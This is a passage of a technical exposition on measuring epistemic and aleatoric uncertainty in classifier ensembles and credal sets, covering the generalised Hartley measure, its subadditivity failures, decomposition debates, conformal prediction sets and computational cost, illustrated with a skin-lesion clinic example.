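If a tenth of the records are missing and there are three diagnoses, GH is 0.158 bits, whatever the known frequencies are.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the coin-tossing learner used, is such a mixture, with ε = s/(n + s) for n real cases and s imaginary ones. With three diagnoses and s = 2, GH falls from 1.585 bits before any biopsies to 0.264 after ten and 0.031 after a hundred, whatever the biopsies show. A clinic that used GH to choose its next biopsies would therefore pick the type of lesion it had sampled least, while one that used the entropy difference could return to a type it already understood.

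### Why non-negative masses matter

When no mass is negative, the lower probability is a belief function, and GH is a true average of Hartley measures. It then has most of their properties, including subadditivity. Suppose A is a set of possible pairs of diagnoses for two photographs. If the number of diagnoses A allows is a for the first photograph and b for the second, A contains at most ab pairs, so its Hartley measure is at most log2 a + log2 b. This inequality holds for every set A, and averaging with non-negative weights preserves it. GH for the two photographs together is therefore at most the sum of their separate values.

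Merging classes cannot raise GH for a belief function either, because merging never enlarges the sets in the average. In the previous section's example, a lesion is a keratosis with probability 0.5 and otherwise a mole or a melanoma in unknown proportions. The masses are 0.5 on {keratosis} and 0.5 on {mole, melanoma}, so GH is 0.5 bits. If the clinic asks only whether the lesion is a mole, GH stays at 0.5 bits, whereas the entropy difference rises from 0.5 to 1 bit.

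Several uniqueness results also apply to belief functions. *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments* (2011) cites Ramer's proof that GH is the only measure of this kind of ignorance that meets a list of conditions including symmetry, continuity, additivity and subadditivity. GH is also the only measure that satisfies Bronevich and Rozenberg's axioms for total uncertainty and assigns 0 to a fair coin.

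However, ordinary ensembles can produce negative masses. Suppose each of three networks rules out a different diagnosis and splits its probability evenly between the other two. Each individual label then has a lower probability of 0, and each pair has one of 0.5. The three pairs have masses of 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, so the full set must have a mass of −0.5 for the masses to sum to 1. The masses can then no longer be pictured as counts of a hundred sorted lesions, because a count cannot be negative. Hüllermeier and colleagues define the masses as numbers between 0 and 1, which is correct only for belief functions.

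The formula still gives a sensible value here, 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.585 = 0.71 bits. To see why, we can write GH directly in terms of lower probabilities. For three classes,

GH = 1.585 − 0.415 × (sum over single labels) − 0.585 × (sum over pairs).

GH is its value under complete ignorance minus an amount for every event whose probability the clinic can bound from below. For the triangle, the sums are 0.6 and 1.5, which again gives 0.458 bits. Both coefficients reduce the score, so raising a lower probability can only lower GH. Abellán and Moral prove that the coefficients have this sign for any number of classes, so GH never falls when the credal set grows. GH is also never negative, because every credal set contains at least one distribution, and a single distribution scores 0.

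### Two photographs with precisely known diagnoses

Subadditivity fails when masses can be negative. Bronevich and Rozenberg show this with the two photographs from the previous section. Each shows a melanoma with a known probability of one half and otherwise a mole, but the diagnoses might always match, always differ, or follow a mixture of the two patterns.

Each of the four possible outcomes has a lower probability of 0, because one of the two patterns excludes it. Two of the six pairs of outcomes, "the diagnoses match" and "the diagnoses differ", also have a lower probability of 0. The other four pairs each fix the diagnosis of one photograph, for instance "the first photograph shows a melanoma", and have a probability of exactly 0.5. Every set of three outcomes has a lower probability of 0.5, and the full set has a lower probability of 1.

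| Sets of outcomes | Number of sets | Lower probability of each | Mass of each | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match; differ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One photograph's diagnosis fixed | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three outcomes | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.585 |
| All four outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each set of three outcomes contains two pairs with a mass of 0.5 each, but its lower probability is 0.5, so its mass is −0.5. The total is GH = 2 − 3.17 + 2 = 0.83 bits. Each photograph alone has a precisely known distribution and therefore a GH of 0, so subadditivity would require the two together to have a GH of 0.

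Abellán and Moral claimed to have proved subadditivity for all credal sets, but their proof assumes that every joint distribution in the credal set is a mixture of distributions in which the two questions are independent. For the two photographs, the only independent distribution gives each outcome a probability of 0.25, so neither pattern is a mixture of independent distributions. Harmanec (1999), in *Measures of Uncertainty and Information*, wrote that the extension to credal sets appeared to preserve all the desirable properties. Abellán and Moral then withdrew their claim in a footnote to a later paper, reporting an error in the proof.

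Chau and colleagues repeat the claim after the correction, in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. They state that GH satisfies all six of their axioms, including subadditivity, and suggest that this may explain its good performance in their experiments. In the example of the two photographs, however, GH violates subadditivity as they define it. GH is subadditive for belief functions but not for lower probabilities in general, and they compute lower probabilities from their ensembles.

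The error probably has little effect on their experiments because, as they note, subadditivity concerns joint questions and matters less when a classifier predicts one label. Even before the correction, Harmanec questioned whether a measure of ignorance needs to be subadditive. He considered the property natural for a measure of uncertainty about a system, but not clearly desirable for a measure of the quality of the evidence.

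The effect of merging classes is harder to justify. If the clinic asks only whether the two diagnoses match, four outcomes become two, and the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. GH rises from 0.83 to 1 bit, although the new question is less detailed and the clinic's information has not changed. The entropy difference can also rise when classes are merged, even for belief functions, whereas GH can rise only when some masses are negative.

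### When ignorance exceeds the total

If GH is the epistemic part of the total S^*, then the aleatoric part must be S^* − GH. For the triangle, this is 1.584 − 0.458 = 1.126 bits, which is lower than the entropy of every distribution in the triangle. The smallest of these entropies is network A's, at 1.157 bits. The remainder therefore does not estimate the randomness under any distribution in the set, and it is a looser lower bound than network A's entropy.

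The remainder can even be negative. Bronevich and Rozenberg give an example with 100 classes, which we can take to be skin conditions: eczema, 35 ordinary conditions and 64 rare ones. The clinic knows only that eczema is at least as probable as all the rare conditions together.

This knowledge gives very few useful lower probabilities. If a set omits eczema or any ordinary condition, its lower probability is 0, because the omitted condition might have all the probability. If it includes all 36 of these but omits some rare ones, its lower probability is 0.5, because the rare conditions can have at most half the probability, with eczema taking the other half. The masses are therefore 0.5 on the set of 36 and 0.5 on the set of 100, which gives

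GH = 0.5 log2 36 + 0.5 log2 100 = log2 60 = 5.91 bits.

The distribution with the highest entropy gives eczema a probability of 8/51, each ordinary condition 1/51 and each rare one 1/408. Its entropy is log2 51 = 5.67 bits. Ignorance then exceeds total uncertainty, so the aleatoric remainder is −0.23 bits. Bronevich and Rozenberg use natural logarithms, so their figures are ln 60 for ignorance and ln 51 for total uncertainty.

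This example has no negative masses. The cause is instead that GH depends on the credal set only through its lower probabilities, which do not include the comparison between eczema and the rare conditions. They imply only that the 36 more common conditions together have a probability of at least one half. This weaker constraint gives a larger credal set, which includes distributions where eczema has probability 0 and the rare conditions share one half. Both sets have the same lower probabilities and therefore the same GH, but the upper entropy of the larger set is 6.58 bits. In effect, the subtraction takes the ignorance of the larger set away from the total uncertainty of the smaller one.

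For the larger set, the remainder is 0.68 bits. The remainder is never negative when the masses are non-negative and the credal set contains every distribution that its lower probabilities allow. Dividing each mass evenly among the labels in its set then gives a distribution in the credal set. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of this distribution is at least the average of the Hartley measures, which is GH.

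Abellán and Moral knew that GH cannot distinguish credal sets with the same lower probabilities, and defended it with a smaller example. Suppose the clinic's credal set contains a distribution in which the lesion is certainly a keratosis, another in which it is a mole or a melanoma with equal probability, and all mixtures of the two. GH is 1 bit for this set. Adding the distributions (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) enlarges the set but leaves GH at 1 bit. They argue that the additions create no imprecision, because in both sets the probability on keratosis can move to the other two labels, half to each, and the larger set only allows the two halves to move one after the other.

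This argument is convincing if imprecision concerns only the probabilities of events. But mole and melanoma are always equally probable in the smaller set, while either can be more probable in the larger one. A clinic that moved from the larger set to the smaller one would have learned something relevant to its choice of diagnosis, yet GH would not change.

Abellán and Moral considered measuring the volume of the credal set instead, but a set can have no volume and still represent substantial ignorance. If the clinic has ruled out keratosis but knows nothing else, the remaining distributions form a line, which has zero area. A generalisation of the Hartley measure should give this set 1 bit.

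### Two other ways to extend the Hartley measure

Bronevich and Rozenberg compare GH with two extensions that never exceed upper entropy. The first, the inner approximation, is the largest GH of any belief function whose credal set fits entirely inside the given one. For the triangle, the belief function with the largest GH assigns masses of 0.3 to mole, 0.3 to melanoma, 0.1 to keratosis and 0.3 to the pair of mole and keratosis. Its distributions run from network C, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is halfway between networks A and B. The triangle therefore scores 0.3 bits instead of 0.458.

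The inner approximation is subadditive, so the joint score of the two photographs cannot exceed the sum of their separate scores. Each photograph has a precisely known distribution and therefore scores 0, which means the joint score is also 0, even though the clinic does not know whether the diagnoses always match or always differ.

The second extension is the logarithm of the largest number of distributions in the credal set that all fully contradict one another. Two distributions fully contradict each other if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other, so a bet on that event is sure to win under one and lose under the other. Complete ignorance about K classes scores log2 K, because the set then includes K distributions that each assign probability 1 to a different label. The two photographs score 1 bit, because "always match" and "always differ" contradict each other.

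This measure is of little use for neural networks, whose usual output function gives every label a probability above zero. No two such predictions fully contradict each other, so an ensemble always scores 0, even if one network gives the mole a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.001. Bronevich and Rozenberg suggest relaxing the definition so that two distributions count as contradictory if their probabilities for some event differ by at least a chosen threshold, but they do not investigate this version. The score would depend heavily on the threshold. Networks A and C disagree about the mole by 0.4, the largest disagreement in the triangle, so the triangle would score 1 bit at a threshold of 0.4 and 0 bits at 0.41.

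The table summarises the properties that Bronevich and Rozenberg establish, along with the scores in bits for the two examples.

| | GH | Inner approximation | Count of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls when the credal set grows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never rises when classes merge | No | No | Yes |
| Subadditive | No | Yes | No |
| Satisfies both of their additivity axioms | Yes | Yes | No |
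| Zero only for a single distribution | Yes | No | No |
| Never exceeds upper entropy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score of the two photographs | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of the triangle | 0.458 | 0.3 | 0 |

None of the three measures is both sensitive to every kind of ignorance and well behaved under merging, the two properties that Bronevich and Rozenberg rank above subadditivity. GH seems the best choice for a classifier that predicts one label at a time, provided that one does not subtract it from upper entropy. Bronevich and Rozenberg think GH might work particularly well for a class of lower probabilities between belief functions and the general case, but leave this to further research. The sum over all 2^K sets is a practical obstacle when there are many classes.

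### Prediction sets

The original Hartley measure is 1 bit for every two-label prediction set, even if one label is much more probable than the other. In conformal prediction, its value also depends on the chosen error level.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) uses all the error levels at once. A label's p-value is the share of cases at least as strange as the new photograph would be with that label. In the earlier example, it was 0.07 for keratosis and 0.18 for melanoma. The prediction set in that example would have contained all three labels at an error level of 5%, and at most the mole at 20%.

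These nested sets define a credal set, in which the upper probability of an event is the largest p-value of any label in it. This requires the largest p-value to be 1, so the method raises the top label's value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, keratosis then has a probability of at most 0.07, and melanoma and keratosis together have at most 0.18. The Möbius masses are 0.82 on the mole, 0.11 on the pair of mole and melanoma, and 0.07 on all three labels.

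If α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_K are the sorted p-values, with α_1 = 1 and α_{K+1} = 0, the formula becomes

GH = Σ (α_j − α_{j+1}) log2 j, for j from 1 to K.

The difference α_j − α_{j+1} is the length of the range of error levels at which the prediction set has exactly j labels, so GH is the average Hartley measure of the prediction set over all error levels. The masses are never negative and at most K are nonzero, so computing GH doesn't require going through all 2^K sets.

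| Sorted p-values | Set size at 10% | Hartley measure at 10% | GH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.18, 0.07 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1, 0.80, 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 0.85 |

Melanoma only just stays in the set in the first row, but it is a strong candidate in the second. GH reflects this difference, but the size of the set does not.

Chau and colleagues treat GH here as a measure of total uncertainty, not epistemic uncertainty, because the p-values mix randomness with ignorance. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion equal probabilities of being a mole or a melanoma, and those probabilities are exactly right. The two labels then have the same p-value. Raising one p-value to 1 leaves the other unchanged, so GH is still positive. More data would not necessarily change this. The same formula can therefore measure ignorance for one credal set and total uncertainty for another, depending on how the designer built the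 set.

Raising the top p-value to 1 also removes a sign that the input is unusual. A photograph unlike anything in the calibration data may have low p-values for every label, which would ordinarily leave its prediction set empty. After the adjustment, its prediction can look confident. Chau and colleagues suggest reporting the original top p-value separately.

The method does not extend from classification to regression. Under common conformal methods, each level of strangeness in the calibration data corresponds to some possible output value, whatever the input. The ranking of strangeness therefore has the same structure for every input, and Chau and colleagues prove that no measure based on this structure alone can distinguish between inputs.

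They tested GH using accuracy-rejection curves on four image data sets with about 100 to 1,000 classes. The table gives the area under each curve as a percentage, for rejection rates up to 90%. For set size, it gives the result at the error level (1%, 5% or 10%) that worked best on that data set. The entropy and the highest probability come directly from the classifier's output.

| Data set | Best set size | Entropy | One minus highest probability | GH |
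|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.08 | 87.31 | 87.28 | 87.31 |
| Caltech-101 | 95.96 | 95.10 | 96.73 | 97.82 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.29 | 85.05 | 85.30 | 85.14 |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.06 | 85.14 | 86.88 | 88.07 |

GH beat set size on all four data sets, by 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points, even with set size at its best level for each one. That level was 1% for Caltech-101 and 10% for the others, which a user would not know in advance. Set size also takes few distinct values, so many photographs tie in the ranking.

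A fixed error level can fail completely. In another experiment, a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had to separate ordinary test images from images of other kinds. At an error level of 10%, set size scored exactly 50% in all four comparisons, the same as guessing. This is probably because the classifier was wrong less than 10% of the time, so a single label met the target for every image. GH scored between 60% and 96%, depending on the images, and beat entropy by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

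The evidence that GH improves on the classifier's own probabilities is weaker. In these experiments, the strangeness score was one minus the label's probability. Calibration then rescales all the probabilities by the same rule, so GH weighs the same probabilities differently but adds no information about the photograph. With three other strangeness scores, Chau and colleagues found that one minus the classifier's highest probability gave better accuracy-rejection curves than GH in every setting they tried.

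The logarithm is also not always the best way to weigh the size of the sets. On ImageNetV2, the logarithm, which gives less weight to labels further down the list, scored 88.07. Using only the second-highest p-value scored 86.17, and adding up the p-values of all labels except the top one scored 82.36, probably because hundreds of implausible labels together outweighed the few serious competitors. But with one of the other strangeness scores, a penalty that levels off faster than the logarithm did better than GH in all seven settings tested.

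## Whether total uncertainty is the sum of its parts

Subtracting GH from upper entropy to get an aleatoric part relies on an assumption that most work on the subject shares:

total uncertainty = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers on belief functions assumed that total uncertainty is the sum of two parts long before machine learning researchers did. They called the parts conflict and nonspecificity, and soon adopted the generalised Hartley measure (GH) for nonspecificity. For conflict, they tried several generalisations of Shannon entropy, including dissonance, discord and strife. Klir (2007) recounts in *Uncertainty and Information* that none of these was subadditive, and that adding GH did not make them so. In the mid-1990s, several researchers found that upper entropy met all the requirements. Harmanec points out that they did not arrive at it by splitting uncertainty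 in two.

Klir still wanted to split upper entropy, because it barely responds to changes in the evidence and doesn't show how much of each kind of uncertainty it contains. Subtracting one part from the total gives the other. The table shows the three splits that result from entropy and the Hartley measure, in bits, for networks A, B and C.

| Split | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Networks A, B and C |
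|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | S(p̄) | Average of S(p_m) | S(p̄) − average of S(p_m) (residual) | 1.4855 = 1.3629 + 0.1226 |
| Hartley | S^* | S^* − GH (residual) | GH | 1.5845 = 1.1260 + 0.4585 |
| Entropy difference | S^* | S_* | S^* − S_* (residual) | 1.5845 = 1.1568 + 0.4277 |

No experiment could refute any of these equations, because each defines its residual term as the total minus the other part. But one can dispute whether the residual measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after. Mutual information is also the networks' average divergence from their mean, and S^* − S_* is the width of a range of entropies, but S^* − GH has no meaning beyond being the remainder. Chau and colleagues think that the entropy difference remains popular partly because it comes with a decomposition.

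### The argument from complete ignorance

Hüllermeier and colleagues raised the main objection to additivity for credal sets, and Wimmer and colleagues later turned it into a general proposition. Suppose there are two classes and the learner has no data.

1. Total uncertainty is at its maximum, since no learner could know less.
2. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum for the same reason.
3. The two measures have the same maximum, here 1 bit.
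4. Total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

Aleatoric uncertainty must then be 1 − 1 = 0. But the learner has no reason to think the outcome isn't random, because the probability of a melanoma might be anything from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that additivity fails whenever the true randomness is positive.

If "aleatoric uncertainty" means the true randomness, additivity fails even without the first three premises. Suppose a clinic has never seen either of two types of lesion. One is always a melanoma, and the other is a melanoma half the time. The clinic knows equally little about both, so any measure of its knowledge gives them the same total and the same epistemic part. If the total were the sum of its parts, the aleatoric part would also be the same for both, but the true randomness is 0 bits for the first type and 1 bit for the second. A sum could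 at best be right on average over many types.

The aleatoric term in any such sum must therefore be either the learner's estimate of the randomness or a bound on it. For a learner who knows nothing, zero is a correct lower bound on the randomness but an absurd estimate of it.

### The total and its ceiling

The premise about the total is hard to reject, since all three splits give complete ignorance a total of 1 bit. (For mutual information, this assumes that a uniform distribution represents ignorance.) But upper entropy also gives a known fair coin 1 bit. Once upper entropy is at this maximum, any increase in the epistemic part lowers the aleatoric part by the same amount. The table shows this for three intervals [a, b] for the probability of a melanoma, where GH = b − a. Its last two columns give two other possible totals.

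| Interval | S^* | GH | S^* − GH | S_* | S_* + GH | S^* + GH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.971 | 1.171 | 1.2 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The remainder S^* − GH falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0. The 0.8 is too low an estimate of the randomness, because every probability between 0.4 and 0.6 gives at least 0.971 bits.

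One could instead start from the parts and define total uncertainty as lower entropy plus GH. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider this sum natural but reject it because it can fall when the credal set grows. In the table, the sum is lower for complete ignorance than for a clinic that has narrowed the probability to between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Whether mutual information escapes

Mutual information violates the premise that epistemic uncertainty is greatest under ignorance, since its value for a uniform belief is only 0.28 bits. Wimmer and colleagues grant that the argument therefore does not apply to mutual information.

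Mutual information can account for all of a total uncertainty of 1 bit only if the average entropy of the individual predictions is zero, which means that every network gives one class a probability of 1. Under each candidate model the outcome then isn't random, although the models differ on what it is, so zero is the right value for the aleatoric part.

Wimmer and colleagues' second objection does apply to mutual information. They ask what justifies adding the aleatoric and epistemic terms, which are not independent because the aleatoric term is an estimate that changes with the learner's knowledge. Dependent quantities can still be added, just as two spouses' wages may depend on each other and still add up to the household's income. But the dependence makes it risky to treat the aleatoric term as a measure of the data alone and the epistemic term as a measure of the model alone.

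*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that small ensembles cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four of five networks assign a probability of 1 to a lesion being a mole, and the fifth assigns melanoma a probability of 0.1. The average probability of melanoma is 0.02, so the total uncertainty is 0.141 bits. The fifth network has an entropy of 0.469 bits and the other four have zero, so the aleatoric part, which is the average entropy, is 0.094 bits. The remaining 0.048 bits are the epistemic part.

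Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other five predictions with a total of 0.141 bits have a smaller aleatoric part. When an ensemble of five is this confident on average, at least about two thirds of its uncertainty is therefore classed as aleatoric, whatever the real cause. With fifty networks, 49 could give a mole a probability of 1 and one could give a melanoma a probability of 1. The total would again be 0.141 bits, but all of it would be epistemic.

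In general, this restriction affects ensembles of N networks when the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits. For more than two classes, the exact boundary is a conjecture that simulations support. Large networks tend to make very confident predictions, many of which fall in the restricted region. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the epistemic share of the total shrank as the networks grew from 4 to 41 million parameters, to about 20% for the largest, and rose when the ensemble had more members. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that the restriction is the only cause, and a small ensemble also underestimates mutual information for purely statistical reasons. A low epistemic share may reflect the number of networks as much as the actual epistemic uncertainty.

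### Giving up the common scale

Wimmer and colleagues suggest that additivity might still hold if the measures did not share a scale. Their example is a two-class split by Hüllermeier and colleagues in which aleatoric uncertainty has a maximum of one half and epistemic uncertainty a maximum of 1. This does not avoid the problem, because total uncertainty also has a maximum of 1, so the aleatoric part is still 0 under complete ignorance.

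The argument fails only if the total can exceed the largest possible epistemic value. The sum S^* + GH can. Under complete ignorance with two classes, it is 2 bits, with 1 bit from GH and 1 from upper entropy, which now serves as the aleatoric part. But this total exceeds log2 K, which violates Harmanec's requirements for a measure of total uncertainty.

The new aleatoric value is probably no better, either. Upper entropy is the most randomness that the credal set allows, so the clinic has replaced the lowest possible value with the highest. A learner who knows nothing has no more reason to report 1 bit of randomness than to report 0. The subtraction gives exactly zero because of the shared scale, but changing the scale cannot give the learner the missing knowledge.

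### Adding different kinds of quantity

Hüllermeier and colleagues also doubt that the two parts can meaningfully be added. Entropy measures how random an outcome is, such as the diagnosis, while GH measures how imprecisely the learner knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Both are in bits only by convention. A surveyor who measures a wall as 3 metres high, give or take 10 centimetres, does not add the error to the height and report a total of 3.1 metres.

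They add that epistemic uncertainty is on a higher level than aleatoric uncertainty and partly includes it. A learner who doesn't know the probabilities also doesn't know how random the outcome is, but a learner who knows them exactly has no epistemic uncertainty, even if the outcome is random.

This objection is strong against the Hartley split but weak against the other two. The terms of the entropy-difference split all come from entropies of the label, and the equation states only that the lower end of a range plus its width equals the upper end. The terms of the mutual-information split are all amounts of uncertainty about the label, namely the amount before learning which network is right, the average amount afterwards, and the reduction.

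Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, treat the mutual-information split as one of a family, with one split for each strictly proper loss. A strictly proper loss is a penalty for predictions that a forecaster can minimise only by reporting their true beliefs. Every such loss has its own entropy, and the entropy of the average prediction always equals the average entropy plus the average disagreement. For a uniform belief about a melanoma's probability, squared error gives a total of 1/2, of which 1/3 is aleatoric and 1/6 epistemic. The epistemic share is 33%, compared with 28% for Shannon entropy. Averaging therefore makes the parts add up under any such loss, but their proportions depend on which loss is used.

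Alamri and colleagues also argue that a two-part sum omits a term. They draw labels from the model's prediction and measure how surprising these labels are under the true probabilities. The expected surprise is the sum of the average entropy, the disagreement, and a "grounding" term for the distance between the average prediction and the true probabilities. Suppose all the networks give a mole a probability of 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5. The expected surprise is 1 bit, made up of 0.469 bits of entropy, no disagreement and 0.531 bits of grounding. The usual split includes only the 0.469 bits, all classed as randomness.

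The grounding term cannot be calculated without the true probabilities, so it cannot replace the usual measures. Alamri and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on an artificial two-class problem where the true probabilities were known. Networks with only one or two hidden units could not represent the curved boundary between the classes, and their predictions stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities even with 20,000 training examples. More data would not have removed this excess, so under the usual reading it would count as aleatoric, even though wider networks removed it.

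### What the remainder can mean

Klir responds to the objections by arguing that the parts need not satisfy the axioms as long as the total does. By this standard, S_* and S^* − S_* need not be subadditive, because their sum, the upper entropy, is. This defends the splits against the charge of breaking axioms, but it would equally justify calling half of the upper entropy aleatoric and the other half epistemic, which would give a coin known to be fair half a bit of epistemic uncertainty. Klir concedes that other measures of conflict could qualify on similar grounds, and prefers S_* for its behaviour and because it applies to all credal sets. A split therefore has to be justified by what its parts mean.

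Another reply is to treat the aleatoric term as a lower bound on the true randomness. Wimmer and colleagues expect total minus epistemic uncertainty to start at zero and rise towards the true value as data arrive. This works for the entropy-difference split because its aleatoric term is the guaranteed minimum, S_*.

In the Hartley split, the parts do not add up to the total uncertainty. An example is the biased coin from the section on upper and lower entropy, which has a 0.9 chance of heads and a true entropy of 0.469 bits. The table assumes that exactly 90% of the tosses land heads.

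| Tosses | Interval | S_* | S^* − GH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | [0.750, 0.917] | 0.414 | 0.645 |
| 100 | [0.882, 0.902] | 0.463 | 0.503 |

After ten tosses, the remainder S^* − GH is well above the true randomness, so it is not a lower bound. It then falls towards the true value. The supplement by Hüllermeier and colleagues shows the same rise and fall in the expected values, even though the total and GH both decrease throughout. They call this questionable and take it to support their conjecture that the two kinds of uncertainty are not fully compatible. The remainder exceeds S_* whenever the entropy difference S^* − S_* exceeds GH, which is common near 0 and 1.

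Wimmer and colleagues also mention weakening the equation to an inequality, so that the total is at most the sum of the parts. The inequality holds whenever the epistemic part is the entropy difference and the true distribution is in the credal set, because the true randomness is then at least S_*. It can fail when GH is the epistemic part. For example, if the interval is [0, 0.2] and the true probability is 0, upper entropy is 0.722 bits, while GH and the true randomness add up to 0.2 bits.

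The most cautious option is to report aleatoric uncertainty as the interval from S_* to S^*, as Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest, and to give epistemic uncertainty separately without adding the two. The interval would be exactly 1 bit for a coin known to be fair, 0.971 to 1 bit for a coin whose probability of heads lies in [0.4, 0.6], and 0 to 1 bit under complete ignorance. The interval describes the learner's knowledge accurately in all three cases, which no single number does.

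González-García and colleagues adopt the same principle for a different family of measures. They require only that neither part exceed the total, and they treat any single figure for aleatoric uncertainty as an extra choice that discards information. But a clinic that wants to rank lesions by randomness has to make that choice. González-García and colleagues rank by the lower end of the interval and use the upper end only to break ties. Under complete ignorance the lower end is zero, so such cases come near the bottom of the aleatoric ranking. The zero does less harm in a ranking, provided the clinic remembers that it is ranking guaranteed randomness and also checks the epistemic measure.

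### Ignorance of probabilities and ignorance of randomness

Keeping the parts separate leaves two possible measures of the epistemic part, GH and the entropy difference. Hüllermeier and colleagues accept both because they concern different unknowns. GH reflects how many candidate probabilities remain, and the entropy difference reflects how many candidate amounts of randomness remain.

Both can reasonably be called measures of epistemic uncertainty. They are zero when the learner knows the distribution, they equal log2 K under complete ignorance, and neither rises when new evidence shrinks the credal set. Between these extremes they can disagree, because different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, melanoma probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 both give an entropy of 0.971 bits, so learning which is correct would show which diagnosis is more likely without changing the entropy.

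Which unknown matters depends on the decision. Suppose the clinic is deciding whether to buy equipment for magnified images, which would help only if plain photographs leave a lot of randomness. For a type of lesion with a melanoma probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the clinic already knows that the photographs do, and the entropy difference of 0.029 bits correctly reflects how little it has left to learn about the amount of randomness. For a type with a probability between 0 and 0.2, the photographs might settle the diagnosis completely or leave up to 0.722 bits of entropy, so more biopsies would be worthwhile before the purchase.

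GH is the better measure for a doctor who has to tell a patient the probability of melanoma. If the doctor must instead name the more likely diagnosis, neither measure is enough, because only the interval [0.4, 0.6] includes probabilities both above and below 0.5.

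## What changes when there are many classes

The lesion classifier has three classes, few enough to work out every measure by hand. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, has 1,000. With that many classes, the generalised Hartley measure (GH) takes too much computation for most credal sets, and very unlikely classes can contribute most of the entropy. Scores also stop being comparable between tasks, and only a limited part of a small ensemble's uncertainty can be counted as epistemic.

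### The cost of going through every subset

Computing the generalized Hartley measure (GH) requires the lower probability of every set of classes, and K classes have 2^K sets. González-García and colleagues' algorithm computes each set's Möbius mass separately, by adding and subtracting the lower probabilities of all its subsets. This makes 3^K pairs of a set and a subset, because each class is in both, only in the larger set, or in neither. Upper entropy needs a solver, but each step of the solver uses only one probability per class from each network. The table assumes ten networks.

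| Classes | Sets (2^K) | Pairs of sets (3^K) | Probabilities read per solver step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 billion | 200 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 1,000 |

At a billion operations per second, the direct sum for 20 classes takes 3.5 seconds per photograph, or nearly ten hours for 10,000. For 100 classes, just listing the sets would take about 40 trillion years. The solver for upper entropy may need dozens or hundreds of steps, but the work per step grows only in proportion to K.

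The direct sum does unnecessary work, because the formula that writes GH in terms of lower probabilities holds for any number of classes and needs only one pass over the 2^K sets. With ten networks and 20 classes, computing GH for one photograph then takes about a hundredth of a second. This makes GH practical for up to perhaps 25 classes, but each additional class doubles the work.

González-García and colleagues report no GH results for their five tabular data sets with more than ten classes. In one of these, the classes are the 26 letters of the alphabet, and the direct sum has 2.5 trillion pairs. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues also treat exact GH as intractable for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

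Upper entropy can also be hard to compute. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses credal sets defined by a lower and an upper probability for each class. On CIFAR-100, a competing method produced intervals about ten times narrower than the paper's, and the general-purpose solver worked so poorly that the paper had to leave that method out of the comparison.

We can find the maximum entropy over such intervals without a general-purpose solver. Moving probability from a more likely class to a less likely one raises entropy, so at the maximum the intervals must allow no such move. We can therefore pick a common level, give each class that probability or the nearest value its interval allows, and adjust the level until the probabilities add up to 1. For the intervals of networks A, B and C, the level is 1/3, which every interval contains, so the uniform distribution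 has the maximum entropy.

### Credal sets with a shortcut

The generalized Hartley measure (GH) takes little computation when only a few sets have nonzero mass and the designer knows which ones. Both conditions hold for a known distribution mixed with complete ignorance and for the nested prediction sets of conformal prediction.

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau and colleagues show that upper entropy takes just as little computation for nested sets. Their procedure lists the masses from the smallest set to the largest and averages neighbouring values until none is larger than the one before it. The result is the distribution in the credal set with the highest entropy. The p-values 1, 0.18 and 0.07 give masses of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, which need no averaging, so upper entropy is 0.85 bits. The p-values 1, 0.80 and 0.09 give masses of 0.20, 0.71 and 0.09. Averaging the first two yields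 (0.455, 0.455, 0.09), with an entropy of 1.35 bits. Lower entropy is always zero here, because these credal sets include the distribution that puts all its mass on the top label.

The shortcut assumes that the upper probability of a set of classes equals the largest upper probability of any class in it. Chau and colleagues call such an upper probability a plausibility measure. González-García and colleagues point out that not all credal sets satisfy this assumption, and an ordinary ensemble usually doesn't. If networks A, B and C satisfied it, the upper probability of "mole or melanoma" would be 0.7, but it is 0.9.

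For an ensemble, the mixture with complete ignorance gives an upper limit on GH that is quick to compute. Let ε be 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the single classes. A mixture with a share ε of complete ignorance gives every set a lower probability no higher than the ensemble's does, so its GH, ε log2 K, is at least as large as the ensemble's. For networks A, B and C, ε is 0.4 and the limit is 0.634 bits, while the exact GH is 0.458 bits.

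### Why many-class classifiers use the entropy difference

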